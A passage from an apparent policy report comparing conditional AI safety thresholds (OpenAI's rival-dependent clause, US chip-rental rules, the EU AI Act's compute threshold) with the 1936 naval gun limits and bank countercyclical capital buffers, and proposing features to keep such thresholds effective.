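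Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient is based in the United States and the supplier reports the shipment. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries unusually high.

The rental limit is a fixed number and does not depend on what China can build. It still becomes stricter in one sense as technology improves, because fewer than 190 chips would reach it if each were four times as powerful as the H200. A fixed number is also easier to check than a claim about rivals. Another advantage is that missing evidence keeps the restriction in place, whereas it usually relieves Anthropic of its duty to delay. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data centre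 refuses or is unable to provide enough information to show that it complies.

It is too early to say whether the rule will hold under pressure. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear legal authority for the whole rule, because the agency previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and Congress has not passed a bill to extend them. BIS could also change the rule quickly. It issued this one as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication while the public still had 60 days to comment.

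Factors other than rivals' technology also influenced the timing. CBS News reports that a scandal at Nvidia the previous week had heightened concern about Chinese companies renting its chips in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government. If The Information's sources are right, the government was speeding up H200 sales to China in the same months that it restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent the same chip elsewhere.

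### The European Union's two definitions

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises as competitors release better models, so a model that leads the field today could fall below it in two years without changing.

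A purely relative definition would be difficult to apply, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the AI Diffusion Rule. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computing it used, but the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

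The compute threshold can stop matching the legal definition over time. Suppose the best models are trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations today and ten times as many in three years. A company that then trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations will be far behind the leaders, but the law will still presume that its model is among the most capable. More models will exceed the threshold even as the definition becomes harder to meet.

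The Commission can change the number and must do so when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. These could justify a change in either direction, depending on what the number is supposed to track. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations could do what a model trained with 10²⁵ can do today. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁴ to keep covering models with the same level of danger. But if frontier models used ten times as much computing by then, covering only models near the frontier would mean raising the threshold to 10²⁶, which is 80 times the lower figure.

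The Act's definition supports the higher figure because it refers to the most advanced models. The higher figure would spare smaller companies from duties designed for the leaders, but, like Meta's uniqueness test, it would also exempt models that remain dangerous. The Commission can limit this problem by designating individual models, using criteria that include the number of users as well as ability, though it would have to identify the dangerous ones first.

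As far as the public record shows, the Commission has kept the number at 10²⁵. The law's reach has therefore gradually widened as companies have used more computing. The fixed number has also kept the rule from loosening, which its definition would allow. There is little evidence so far that the rule has made developers do anything against their own interests. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could not fine model developers until a year later. Several of the largest developers were already publishing safety policies and testing their models before then.

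The EU's rule has better checks than the American ones on who decides which models are covered and who can change the threshold. A developer has to persuade the Commission that its model deserves an exemption, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model it has missed. To change the threshold, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a measure that amends certain details of a law without a full new vote. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission therefore could not abandon the threshold simply by announcing a change, though it could still come under pressure from governments that want their own AI companies to catch up with American and Chinese ones.

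## The 1936 naval gun limit that rose when Japan stayed out

In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited the guns on new battleships to a 14-inch bore. The limit would rise to 16 inches if certain other powers did not accept it within about a year. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The treaty is a close precedent for OpenAI's clause on careless rivals. It is also useful as evidence because the diplomatic files are now open, so historians can compare what each government believed about Japan with what Japan was building.

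### Two ways to raise a limit

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy had signed an earlier treaty at Washington in 1922 that capped battleships at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also gave Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. By 1936 Japan wanted parity, and it left the London conference without signing. The chief American delegate told the Senate that the absence of Japan and Italy was a regrettable omission (Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*).

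According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Britain pushed for smaller guns, largely to save money. American planners distrusted Japan and disliked the idea, so the negotiators paired the lower limit with a provision for returning to 16 inches.

Under the treaty text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the gun limit would rise from 14 to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had failed to agree to 14 inches by the time the treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Silence counted as refusal, so nobody had to find out what guns Japan was making. The new limit would stay at 16 inches however large Japan's guns turned out to be.

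The tonnage limit depended on Article 25, which diplomats called the escalator clause. It applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits on size or guns. A signatory that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The signatories would then consult to try to keep any departures small. Three months after the first notice, every signatory could exceed the limits, including those that had not asked to. Article 25 set no new limit, and each government could go as far as it thought its security required.

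The signatories also promised to tell one another each ship's size, speed and guns at least four months before laying its keel, the first step in assembling the hull. If they changed the design significantly, they had to wait another four months. Another article let a government change its building programme for other reasons of national security, but not because of what another signatory was building within the limits. This prevented two governments that were both within the limits from each using the other's ships as an excuse to build more.

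### Japan's refusal

American diplomats doubted early on that Japan would agree to the limit. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1936) reported that naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build battleships of up to 50,000 tons. His British colleague had told him in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns.

Britain tried diplomatic pressure in January 1937. The American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that Britain would tell Japan that all the other main naval powers had agreed to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and ask whether Japan wanted to be the only one opposed. Japan replied that it would not accept limits on the type of ship without limits on numbers (Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*). It formally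 declined on 27 March, as Britain's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard (1937)).

The limit therefore rose from 14 to 16 inches on 1 April, before the treaty was in force, so the 14-inch limit never legally bound anyone. Australia and Canada did not ratify the treaty until 29 July, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between His Majesty in respect of the United Kingdom* (1936).

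The United States still hesitated to use its new freedom. In June it offered the other four Washington powers another chance to keep to 14-inch guns and asked for replies within about two weeks (U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*). Japan refused again, which Otago Daily Times' *GUN CALIBRES* (1937) attributed to the "advantages of liberty and secrecy". On 10 July the United States announced, "with the greatest reluctance", that its two new battleships would carry 16-inch guns. Poverty Bay Herald's *MOUNTING BIG GUNS* (1937) reported that officials in Washington thought Japan was rejecting every naval limit until it got parity, and did not take its refusal to mean that it wanted guns larger than 16 inches.

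### What it cost to wait

Britain had to choose the guns for its new battleships before Japan answered, and it chose 14-inch guns because it expected that limit. The old treaties allowed new battleships from January 1937, and Britain laid the keels of *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on the first day of that month. By March, according to Southland Times' *JAPAN’S REFUSAL TO LIMIT GUNS* (1937), Britain had decided to keep the 14-inch guns whatever Japan did, because it considered its new rapid-firing gun so efficient. The three later ships of the class carried the same guns. Britain then designed the Lion class with 16-inch guns but never completed any of the ships.

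The United States had more time. Roosevelt ordered work on two battleships in January (*Statement by President Roosevelt*, 1937), but the navy did not lay the first keel until 27 October. The designers had planned for twelve 14-inch guns in three turrets of four. After the July decision, they substituted three turrets of three 16-inch guns. They did not redesign the armour, which they had meant to withstand 14-inch shells, so the North Carolina class could not reliably withstand shells of the size it fired.

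Japan laid the keel of *Yamato* eight days after the Americans laid *North Carolina*'s. Japan kept the ship's size secret and labelled the guns 16-inch, although they were considerably larger.

| Class | First keel laid | Main guns | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| King George V (Britain) | January 1937 | Ten 14-inch | Designed for 35,000 tons |
| North Carolina (United States) | October 1937 | Nine 16-inch | Designed for 35,000 tons |
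| Yamato (Japan) | November 1937 | Nine 18.1-inch | More than 60,000 tons |

A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its calibre, so a 16-inch shell weighs about one and a half times as much as a 14-inch shell, and an 18.1-inch shell about twice as much. Britain was the most disadvantaged because it had to commit before the trigger date. The United States could adapt its guns only because its designers had left room for the change and its ships were less far along in construction.

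It is harder to show that the smaller guns hurt Britain in war. No *King George V*-class battleship fought a *Yamato*-class one. Japanese aircraft sank *Prince of Wales* in 1941, and American aircraft later sank *Yamato* and her sister ship. The treaty limited gun calibre, which was becoming less important to naval power, and a different calibre would not have saved any of these ships.

### Proving what Japan was building

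By early 1938 the signatories had heard persistent rumours about oversized Japanese battleships. One member of Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons, and Time reported 46,000. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States told Japan that they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were false (Hansard (1938)).

Japan declined a week later, arguing that sharing information would not lead to fair disarmament without limits on numbers (reply reproduced by ibiblio). It also refused to discuss future limits (Hansard, 1938).

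Article 25 applied only if an oversized ship existed, and the signatories could not prove that one did. France said it had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building any (Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). Norman Davis, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, made the same objection in Washington. He favoured the treaty's article on other changes in national security, but it would have allowed changes only to the current year's building programme. The US Navy preferred Article 25, which would lift the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty's life (Moffat, in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*).

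In March 1938, Hull conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese violation, although *Yamato*'s keel had been laid four months earlier (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He still agreed to use Article 25. He suggested saying that Japan's refusal to give information left the signatories no alternative but to accept the reports (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). Britain's formal notice used the same reasoning and treated the reports as "substantially correct" (Wairarapa Times-Age's *NAVAL FORCE* (1938)).

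Japan's refusal to answer was weaker evidence that it was exceeding the limits than the notices implied. Japan had been refusing naval limits since before the treaty because it wanted parity, and its navy minister had publicly defended secrecy about shipbuilding in December 1936. It might well have refused to answer even if all its ships had been within the limits. The signatories correctly concluded that Japan was exceeding them, but their evidence was poor and they underestimated the ship's size by at least 14,000 tons.

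If the signatories had insisted on the stricter confirmation that OpenAI's clause requires, Article 25 would have held them to 35,000 tons while Japan built a ship nearly twice that size. But a lower standard is also dangerous, because it lets a party relax its limits based on a rumour whenever a rival keeps its plans secret.

There was briefly a chance of a private settlement. According to Johnson's telegram, the Japanese ambassador in London asked on his own initiative what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to confirm that it was building nothing outside the limits, give its maximum tonnages and calibres, and warn of any change. Britain would not need to publish the figures. Japan could not truthfully have said that it was building within the limits. British officials had little hope of a settlement, and none was reached.

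### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Britain and the United States gave notice at the end of March, and the signatories then had three months to agree how far to depart from the treaty's limits. The United States at first wanted no upper limit. Britain's naval staff argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. France feared that having no limit on battleships would start a race among the European navies that might spread to smaller ships (Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*).

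The British and French arguments had some effect. In early May the United States offered to accept a ceiling of 45,000 tons and keep the 16-inch limit on guns (Hull's later telegram to Kennedy). When Britain pressed for a lower ceiling, Hull answered that the choice was 45,000 tons or complete freedom for everyone (Hull's reply to Kennedy).

The three governments signed a protocol setting a limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on. Britain promised not to exceed 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European powers would do the same (Hansard (1938)). France had already said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher (Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*).

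Article 25 therefore made the relaxation slower, more public and smaller than it would otherwise have been. The United States would probably have set no ceiling if it had acted alone, as its navy wished. It accepted one because it had to consult its partners, and two of them volunteered to stay lower. Judged by the four questions about holding under pressure, the treaty's main strength was its procedure for changing the rule, which kept any signatory from rewriting the limit as soon as it became inconvenient.

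The relaxation that Japan triggered in the Pacific also allowed Germany, which had no part in the dispute, to build larger battleships in Europe. Britain had a separate agreement with Germany containing similar limits, and on the same day it signed a protocol raising Germany's ceiling too.

None of this restrained Japan. Its designers had started work on the *Yamato* class in 1934, before the treaty existed. Grew's attachés had understood that a few enormous ships appealed to Japan because they might make existing fleets obsolete and give it equality without equal numbers. The threat of 16-inch guns could not deter a navy planning 18.1-inch ones. Japan also used the signatories' response as an excuse. In April, the Domei news agency reported that Japan would be "compelled" to build bigger ships if others exceeded 35,000 tons, although Japan had begun building such ships five months earlier.

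### Where the comparison with AI fails

A larger gun gave a navy some protection against a rival's larger ship, so matching Japan made military sense even though it made the sea more dangerous. An AI developer gains no such protection by weakening its filters, because if a rival releases a model that helps novices make weapons, a second unfiltered model defends no one against the first. The naval case therefore supports conditional rules about capability, such as how fast to develop, more than conditional rules about safeguards against misuse.

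Governments building battleships also had much more time than AI developers do. *North Carolina* took about 41 months from keel laying to commissioning, so a three-month consultation equaled about 7 percent of the time needed to build a ship. *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941, more than three years after the signatories raised their limit. Amodei says the leading American AI developers are usually only a few months apart, so a three-month wait could use up a company's entire lead.

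Naval limits were also easier to measure. A gun's calibre is a single number, and everyone agreed on how to calculate a ship's tonnage, whereas AI developers have no comparable unit for the strength of a safeguard. Even so, Japan hid both the calibre of its guns and the tonnage of its ships.

The signatories also asked Japan to join them, gave it a deadline and told it what would follow if it refused. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to approach a rival before relaxing its own requirements. The 1937 and 1938 exchanges suggest that such an approach might not change a determined rival's plans. But Japan's answers gave the other governments a dated, public refusal to act on, which they could not have obtained by watching its shipyards.

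## Bank capital requirements that rise and fall with credit

The countercyclical capital buffer, a rule for banks, is meant to rise and fall, whereas the naval gun limit rose once and never came back down. Banks hold extra capital while lending is booming and may use it when the economy weakens. The buffer is part of Basel III, international standards that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, drew up after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

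A bank's capital is money it doesn't have to pay back, mostly shareholders' investment and past profits. When borrowers default, the bank's capital takes the loss before its depositors do. Regulators set a bank's minimum capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

A fixed requirement can make a slump worse. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100, must hold 10 percent in capital, and has exactly 10. If it loses 1 and can't raise more, its remaining 9 supports assets of only 90, so it has to cut about a tenth of its lending. If many banks do this at once, even sound businesses lose their loans. If one of the ten percentage points is a countercyclical buffer, the regulator can drop that point from the requirement and the bank can keep lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating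 the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives keeping credit available in a slump as the buffer's main purpose, and calls any slowing of the boom a "positive side benefit".

### The formula

Regulators start from the ratio of credit to GDP, which compares what households and non-financial companies owe with what the country produces in a year. They calculate the ratio's long-term trend, using only data available at the time and giving more weight to recent years. The gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points. If the gap is 2 or less, the guide is zero. If it is 10 or more, the guide is 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In between, the guide is

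2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

If credit is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points. That is halfway between 2 and 10, so the guide is 2.5 percent × 4/8 = 1.25 percent. A bank with risk-weighted assets of £100 billion in that country would need another £1.25 billion of capital.

The Basel Committee chose the credit-to-GDP gap after comparing it with other warning signs. House and share prices rose before crises, but they tended to fall back towards their trends well before banks got into trouble, so a rule that followed them would have released the buffer too early. Bank losses were low throughout good times and didn't distinguish an ordinary expansion from a dangerous one. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness, but accepts that many criticisms have merit.

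The measure covers all lending to households and companies, including by foreign banks and non-bank funds, so a bank's requirement depends partly on its competitors. If they lend recklessly, total credit grows and every bank, however cautious, may have to hold more capital. OpenAI's clause works the other way, letting the company relax its requirements when a rival is careless. The bank rule is based on the view that a bank can suffer in a crash it did nothing to cause, and so needs more protection when others take risks.

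### Notice, judgement and reciprocity

Regulators announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months before it takes effect, which gives banks time to build capital out of profits instead of cutting loans. If a regulator spots a boom late, the crash may therefore come before banks have the extra capital. Regulators can lower the buffer immediately.

Regulators must calculate the guide but don't have to follow it, because it can be badly misleading. Suppose credit is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 146 percent, which makes the gap 4 percentage points and the guide 0.625 percent. If GDP then falls by 4 percent while credit stays the same and the trend barely moves, the ratio rises to about 156 percent and the gap to just over 10 points. Following the formula would quadruple the requirement to 2.5 percent during a recession. Germany avoids this by keeping the previous quarter's guide whenever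 real GDP is lower than a year before, as the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* explains.

European Union law follows a principle of "guided discretion", according to a 2014 recommendation reproduced by Lexaris. Authorities publish the guide every quarter, then use their own judgement to set the rate. This is a compromise between commitment and flexibility, a trade-off that Kydland and Prescott studied. The guide doesn't bind the authorities, but outsiders can compare the decision with it.

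Under Basel III's reciprocity rules, a bank's buffer rate depends on where its borrowers are, wherever the bank has its headquarters. Otherwise, a bank from a country with no buffer could lend more cheaply in a country that had one, and the local regulator might hesitate to raise the rate for fear of hurting its own banks. A bank with three quarters of its relevant lending in a country with a 2 percent rate and one quarter in a country with a zero rate has a combined rate of 1.5 percent. Its home regulator may demand more than the borrower's country does, but should not demand less.

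This protection applies automatically only to rates of up to 2.5 percent, and it doesn't cover lenders that aren't banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) reports that some respondents told the Bank capital requirements had pushed lending towards these non-bank lenders. The Bank replied that non-bank lenders may be better suited to some risky loans, because they don't rely on deposits that customers expect to be safe.

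### Whether regulators raised the buffer in time

Britain has used the buffer actively. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the rate, and has twice cut it to zero.

| Decision | Rate for lending to UK borrowers |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | 0.5%, as a first step towards 1% |
| July 2016 | 0%, after the vote to leave the EU |
| June 2017 | 0.5% |
| November 2017 | 1% |
| 2019 | 2%, due by December 2020 |
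| March 2020 | 0%, at the start of the pandemic |
| December 2021 | 1% |
| July 2022 | 2%, in force from July 2023 |

The committee first cut the buffer only three months after asking for it. Banks normally get up to a year to comply, so the committee probably cancelled most of a future requirement rather than one banks were already meeting.

The second cut released capital that banks had been required to hold, but only half of what the committee wanted. The Bank of England noted in its announcement that the rate had been 1 percent and was due to reach 2 percent by December. The committee hadn't misjudged the credit cycle, since nobody had foreseen a pandemic. But because of the notice period, the second percentage point wasn't in place when the shock came.

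The committee also restored the buffer after the emergency, but the 2 percent rate did not come into force until three years and four months after the March 2020 cut. In 2020 the Dutch central bank lowered another buffer for the three largest Dutch banks and promised a 2 percent countercyclical rate once the crisis had sufficiently subsided. It kept that promise, and the rate applied in full from May 2024. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) describes both cases, which show that regulators can reverse a relaxation before it becomes permanent.

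The United States had no buffer to release in 2020 because the Federal Reserve Board had kept the rate at zero. The Board voted to do so in October 2016 (Federal Reserve Board, 2016) and again in March 2019, late in a long expansion, by four votes to one (RegReport, *Fed Board votes to keep countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) at 0%*, 2019). It made the same decision in December 2020 (Federal Reserve Board, 2020). According to the law firm Davis Polk's note on one of these decisions, *Federal Reserve Maintains 0% Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, the Board had never deployed the buffer since its introduction in 2015.

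It is hard to prove that the Federal Reserve broke its own rule. The Federal Reserve Board (2019) described the buffer as a tool for times of "elevated risk of above-normal future losses", so a board that sees only normal risk can leave it at zero indefinitely. A zero buffer also didn't mean that American banks had little capital. In December 2025, the Bank of England published a comparison that adjusted for differences in how the UK and the US capture risk. It found that risk-based requirements appeared to be lower in the UK, though some banks disputed the size of the adjustment. The Federal Reserve could argue that a high permanent requirement made a variable one less necessary. That would support the claim that American banks were safe, but it wouldn't be evidence that the variable rule works.

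A variable rule can also leave banks with less capital than a fixed rule would. This happens if a regulator sets permanent requirements lower because it plans to use the buffer actively, then fails to raise the buffer. According to the December 2025 issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Financial Policy Committee originally set its benchmark for permanent capital lower partly because it intended to use the buffer actively. Without that intention and its other judgements about reforms since the crisis, the benchmark would have been "materially higher".

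Regulators may identify a risk too late or underestimate it. Partly for this reason, some have adopted a positive neutral rate, under which banks hold some buffer even when risks are neither low nor high. In a 2024 survey, the Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted this approach or were adopting it, with rates from 0.5 to 2 percent. They include Australia at 1 percent, Sweden at 2 percent and Spain at 1 percent from October 2026. Hong Kong had to amend its legislation in 2023 to remove excessive credit growth as a condition for having a buffer.

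The approach has since spread further in Europe. Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers* reports that 17 countries in the European Economic Area alone now use it. Their authorities don't expect it to raise requirements at the peak of the cycle, so most are asking banks to build capital earlier rather than to build more. The approach remains optional under the Basel standards.

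A positive neutral rate helps with surprises but only partly addresses a credit boom. The Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. That is well above the neutral rate of 2 percent, and above the maximum of 2.5 percent that other countries must recognise. As of late 2024, no authority had ever set a rate above 2.5 percent.

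No one yet knows whether regulators would set the rate that high in a real boom. In March 2026 the Financial Policy Committee left the rate at 2 percent although global risks had increased, because it judged that banks had enough capital (Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026)). It made the same choice in July, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 Financial Stability Report* (2026). The decision may well be right, but a regulator that never wanted to raise the rate could give the same reason.

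### Whether releasing the buffer kept loans flowing

The most detailed evidence comes from an older Spanish rule called dynamic provisioning. From 2000, Spanish banks had to set aside a formula-based part of their profits in good years to cover losses that had not yet shown up on any particular loan. They could draw on this fund in bad years. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) studied the rule's effects in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply*, using records of business loans in Spain from 1999 to 2010.

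They had to separate banks' willingness to lend from companies' wish to borrow, since both fall in a recession. To do this, they compared different banks' lending to the same company at the same time. Suppose a company borrows from two banks, and in a crisis the bank with the larger fund cuts its loan by 5 percent while the other cuts its loan by 14 percent. The company's own troubles can't easily explain the difference. The rule helped make this comparison possible because it affected banks differently depending on the kinds of loans they made.

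When the rule began in 2000, banks that had to set aside more reduced their lending to a given company more than other banks did. Companies made up the difference elsewhere, and the study found that within three quarters their total credit was not discernibly lower. It also found no effect on their assets, employment or survival. The rule built up banks' protection with little harm to borrowers, but because companies could replace the lost credit, it did little to slow the boom.

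In the crisis, companies could not switch banks so easily. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) found that an extra percentage point of buffer raised credit to companies by 9 percentage points, employment at those companies by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. In the 2012 draft of the study, the estimated gain in employment was only 2.7 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

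These figures mostly concern how much banks had saved before the crisis. The study also examined what happened after Spain relaxed the rule in late 2008, lowering the minimum that banks had to keep in the fund from 33 percent to 10 percent of the losses the rule assumed were hidden in their loans. The change mattered most to banks that were already close to the old minimum. In the 2012 draft, companies that borrowed from those banks had 6 percent more credit and 0.7 percent more assets as a result. So letting banks use the fund had a benefit beyond that of having built it up.

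The relaxation may also have encouraged risky lending. Smaller companies and those with less capital benefited most, which Jiménez and colleagues regard as consistent with "gambling for resurrection", where a weak bank makes risky loans in the hope of recovering. The effect was smaller at banks with many bad loans, possibly because investors already demanded that they hold more capital than the regulator required, so lowering the legal requirement changed little.

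Comparisons between banks also can't measure how much the rule helped Spain as a whole. If a well-protected bank took customers from a weaker one, the difference between them would overstate the total gain, though the study did find that companies benefited when all their loans were counted. The published version notes regulatory arbitrage by banks that the rule affected less or not at all. Even with the rule, Spain's GDP fell by 3.7 percent in 2009, and unemployment later passed 23 percent.

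The pandemic was the first large test of releasing the Basel buffer itself. The Bank of England estimated that its cut to the buffer could support up to £190 billion of lending, as Central Bank News' *Bank of England cuts rate 50 bps* (2020) reported, but banks were free to lend less. Under the Basel guidance, banks can also pay out released capital to shareholders unless a supervisor stops them. On the day the cut was announced, Britain's supervisor told banks that it expected them not to increase dividends (Prudential Regulation Authority's *Statement by the PRA accompanying measures announced by the Financial Policy Committee* (2020)).

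Banks seem to have responded as the regulator hoped. The Bank of England cites a 2023 study by Mathur and colleagues, which found that the banks whose requirements fell most tightened their lending conditions less. They were also less likely to take other steps that would protect their capital but harm the economy. Like the Spanish study, this one compares banks with one another, which helps to rule out causes that affected all of them. This matters because the Bank of England also cut interest rates and announced a scheme of cheap funding on the day it lowered the requirements, so total lending would reveal little about the effect of the lower requirements. Even so, the banks with the largest cuts in requirements were those with the most UK lending, and they may have differed from the others in ways that also mattered during the pandemic.

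Sweden's regulator reached a similar view after cutting its buffer from 2.5 percent to zero in March 2020. It saw a good effect from the cut, which was one reason it adopted a positive neutral rate a year later. The Czech Republic was more cautious, lowering its rate to 1 percent in March 2020 and 0.5 percent in June, and keeping the rest of the buffer in case losses grew.

A regulator has to release a buffer explicitly because banks are reluctant to use capital that still counts towards a requirement, even when they are allowed to. If a bank's capital falls into its buffers, it faces automatic limits on dividends and some other payments. It also doesn't know how the supervisor will react or how quickly it will have to rebuild its capital. Banks told the Bank of England that they worry about looking weak to investors and comparing badly with their peers. A release lowers the requirement for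 all banks at once, so a bank that uses the capital stands out less.

In July 2026 the Bank of England set out a long-term goal of replacing several overlapping capital buffers with a single one that it could release in a crisis and that banks could use without automatic limits on payments. As a first step, it proposed making the buffer for banks that matter most to the domestic economy releasable too. Future stress tests would use the buffer rate in force at the time, so that a test couldn't force banks to rebuild their buffers sooner than the regulator had planned. No crisis has tested these proposals. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) still names the countercyclical buffer as the only one that the international framework designates as releasable.

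The evidence is therefore stronger for loosening capital requirements than for tightening them. Where banks had a buffer, releasing it probably supported lending, both in Spain and during the pandemic. Regulators have been less reliable at building buffers in advance, and their main remedy has been to rely less on recognising a boom.

### How banks differ from AI developers

A public authority, not the bank, decides when a downturn has begun and banks can hold less capital. It uses national statistics that outsiders can also check, and a bank that dislikes the result can't rewrite the standard. OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether their triggers have been met, and they can amend their own policies.

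The authority faces pressure not to raise the buffer, because doing so imposes a visible cost on banks and borrowers now to prevent a crisis that may never come. The Basel guidance acknowledges a possible "inaction bias" among regulators. But a regulator that gives in earns no profit from the extra lending.

Large banks have some influence over how much capital they need, because they use their own models to estimate how risky some of their loans are. In Britain the average risk weight has fallen over the past decade. The Bank of England finds some evidence that loans have become safer, but it also sees growth in complex lending whose risk is harder to measure. Regulators guard against errors in risk estimates with a second requirement, the leverage ratio. It treats all of a bank's assets alike, regardless of estimated risk, and AI developers have no equivalent measure.

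When a regulator releases the countercyclical buffer, the other requirements stay in place. Britain's buffer of 2 percent is small compared with the Bank of England's benchmark of about 13 percent for a bank's main forms of capital. The remaining requirements set a fixed minimum, unlike OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival.

Capital also differs from AI safeguards in that it is meant to be used up. A bank builds it up to absorb losses, and holding on to all of it in a crisis can harm the public by cutting off loans. A filter that stops a novice from getting help with a weapon isn't used up by working, so a crisis gives no similar reason to relax it.

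## Proposals for keeping conditional thresholds effective

A developer with a relaxing clause usually decides for itself whether the clause applies, how far to relax and when to stop. The naval treaty and the bank buffer each took some of those decisions away from the party that stood to gain. AI rules could do the same with five features: an outside judge of the trigger, a fixed floor, quick tightening with slow relaxation, public notice with reasons, and an expiry date for any relaxation. As far as the public record shows, no developer has adopted all five, but parts of them exist in company programmes, law and proposals from November 2026.

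### Five features applied to one release

The three equally capable developers from earlier have safeguards at 10 (A), 8 (B) and 2 (C) on a scale from 0 to 10. C releases its model on 1 March and withdraws it on 1 September. The table compares a clause that A applies alone, which only requires A to stay above C, with a rule that has all five features. The dates and levels are invented.

| Date | Event | A's level if it decides alone | A's level with all five features |
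|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | C releases its model | 10 | 10 |
| 15 March | A concludes that C lacks safeguards | 3 | 10 |
| 1 April | The judge agrees, and A publishes a notice | 3 | 10 |
| 1 July | A three-month wait ends | 3 | 7, the floor |
| 1 September | C withdraws its model | 3 | 7 |
| 8 September | A's deadline for restoring its safeguards | 3 | 10 |

The judge is there to stop A from calling C careless when it isn't. In the earlier game with a prize of 10, a false declaration gained a developer 7 in a single round and an honest one gained 1. Even a judge that makes mistakes can deter false declarations without deterring honest ones. Suppose A can relax only with the judge's approval and pays a fine if the judge rejects its declaration, and the judge rejects 80 percent of false declarations. A false declaration then gains 7 one time in five, worth 1.4 on average, and A pays the fine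 the other four times, so any fine above 1.75 makes lying unprofitable. With a fine of about 1.75, an honest declaration is still worth making as long as the judge rejects fewer than 36 percent of honest declarations.

Getting access to C is the harder problem, as it is for OpenAI under its own clause. A judge can test a released model's filters much as a customer would, but it needs C's cooperation to investigate further, and a careless company has little reason to cooperate.

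A fixed floor limits the damage when the judge is wrong or the evidence is ambiguous. On the earlier assumptions, if attackers pick one of the three models at random, they get help 43 percent of the time with A at the floor of 7, compared with 57 percent with A at 3. But if every attacker looks for the weakest model, the floor costs A money and protects nobody until C withdraws. Someone also has to choose the number. A floor defined by a list of tools goes out of date as attackers learn to get round those tools. A floor defined by results, such as the share of expert attacks that the safeguards block, would last longer.

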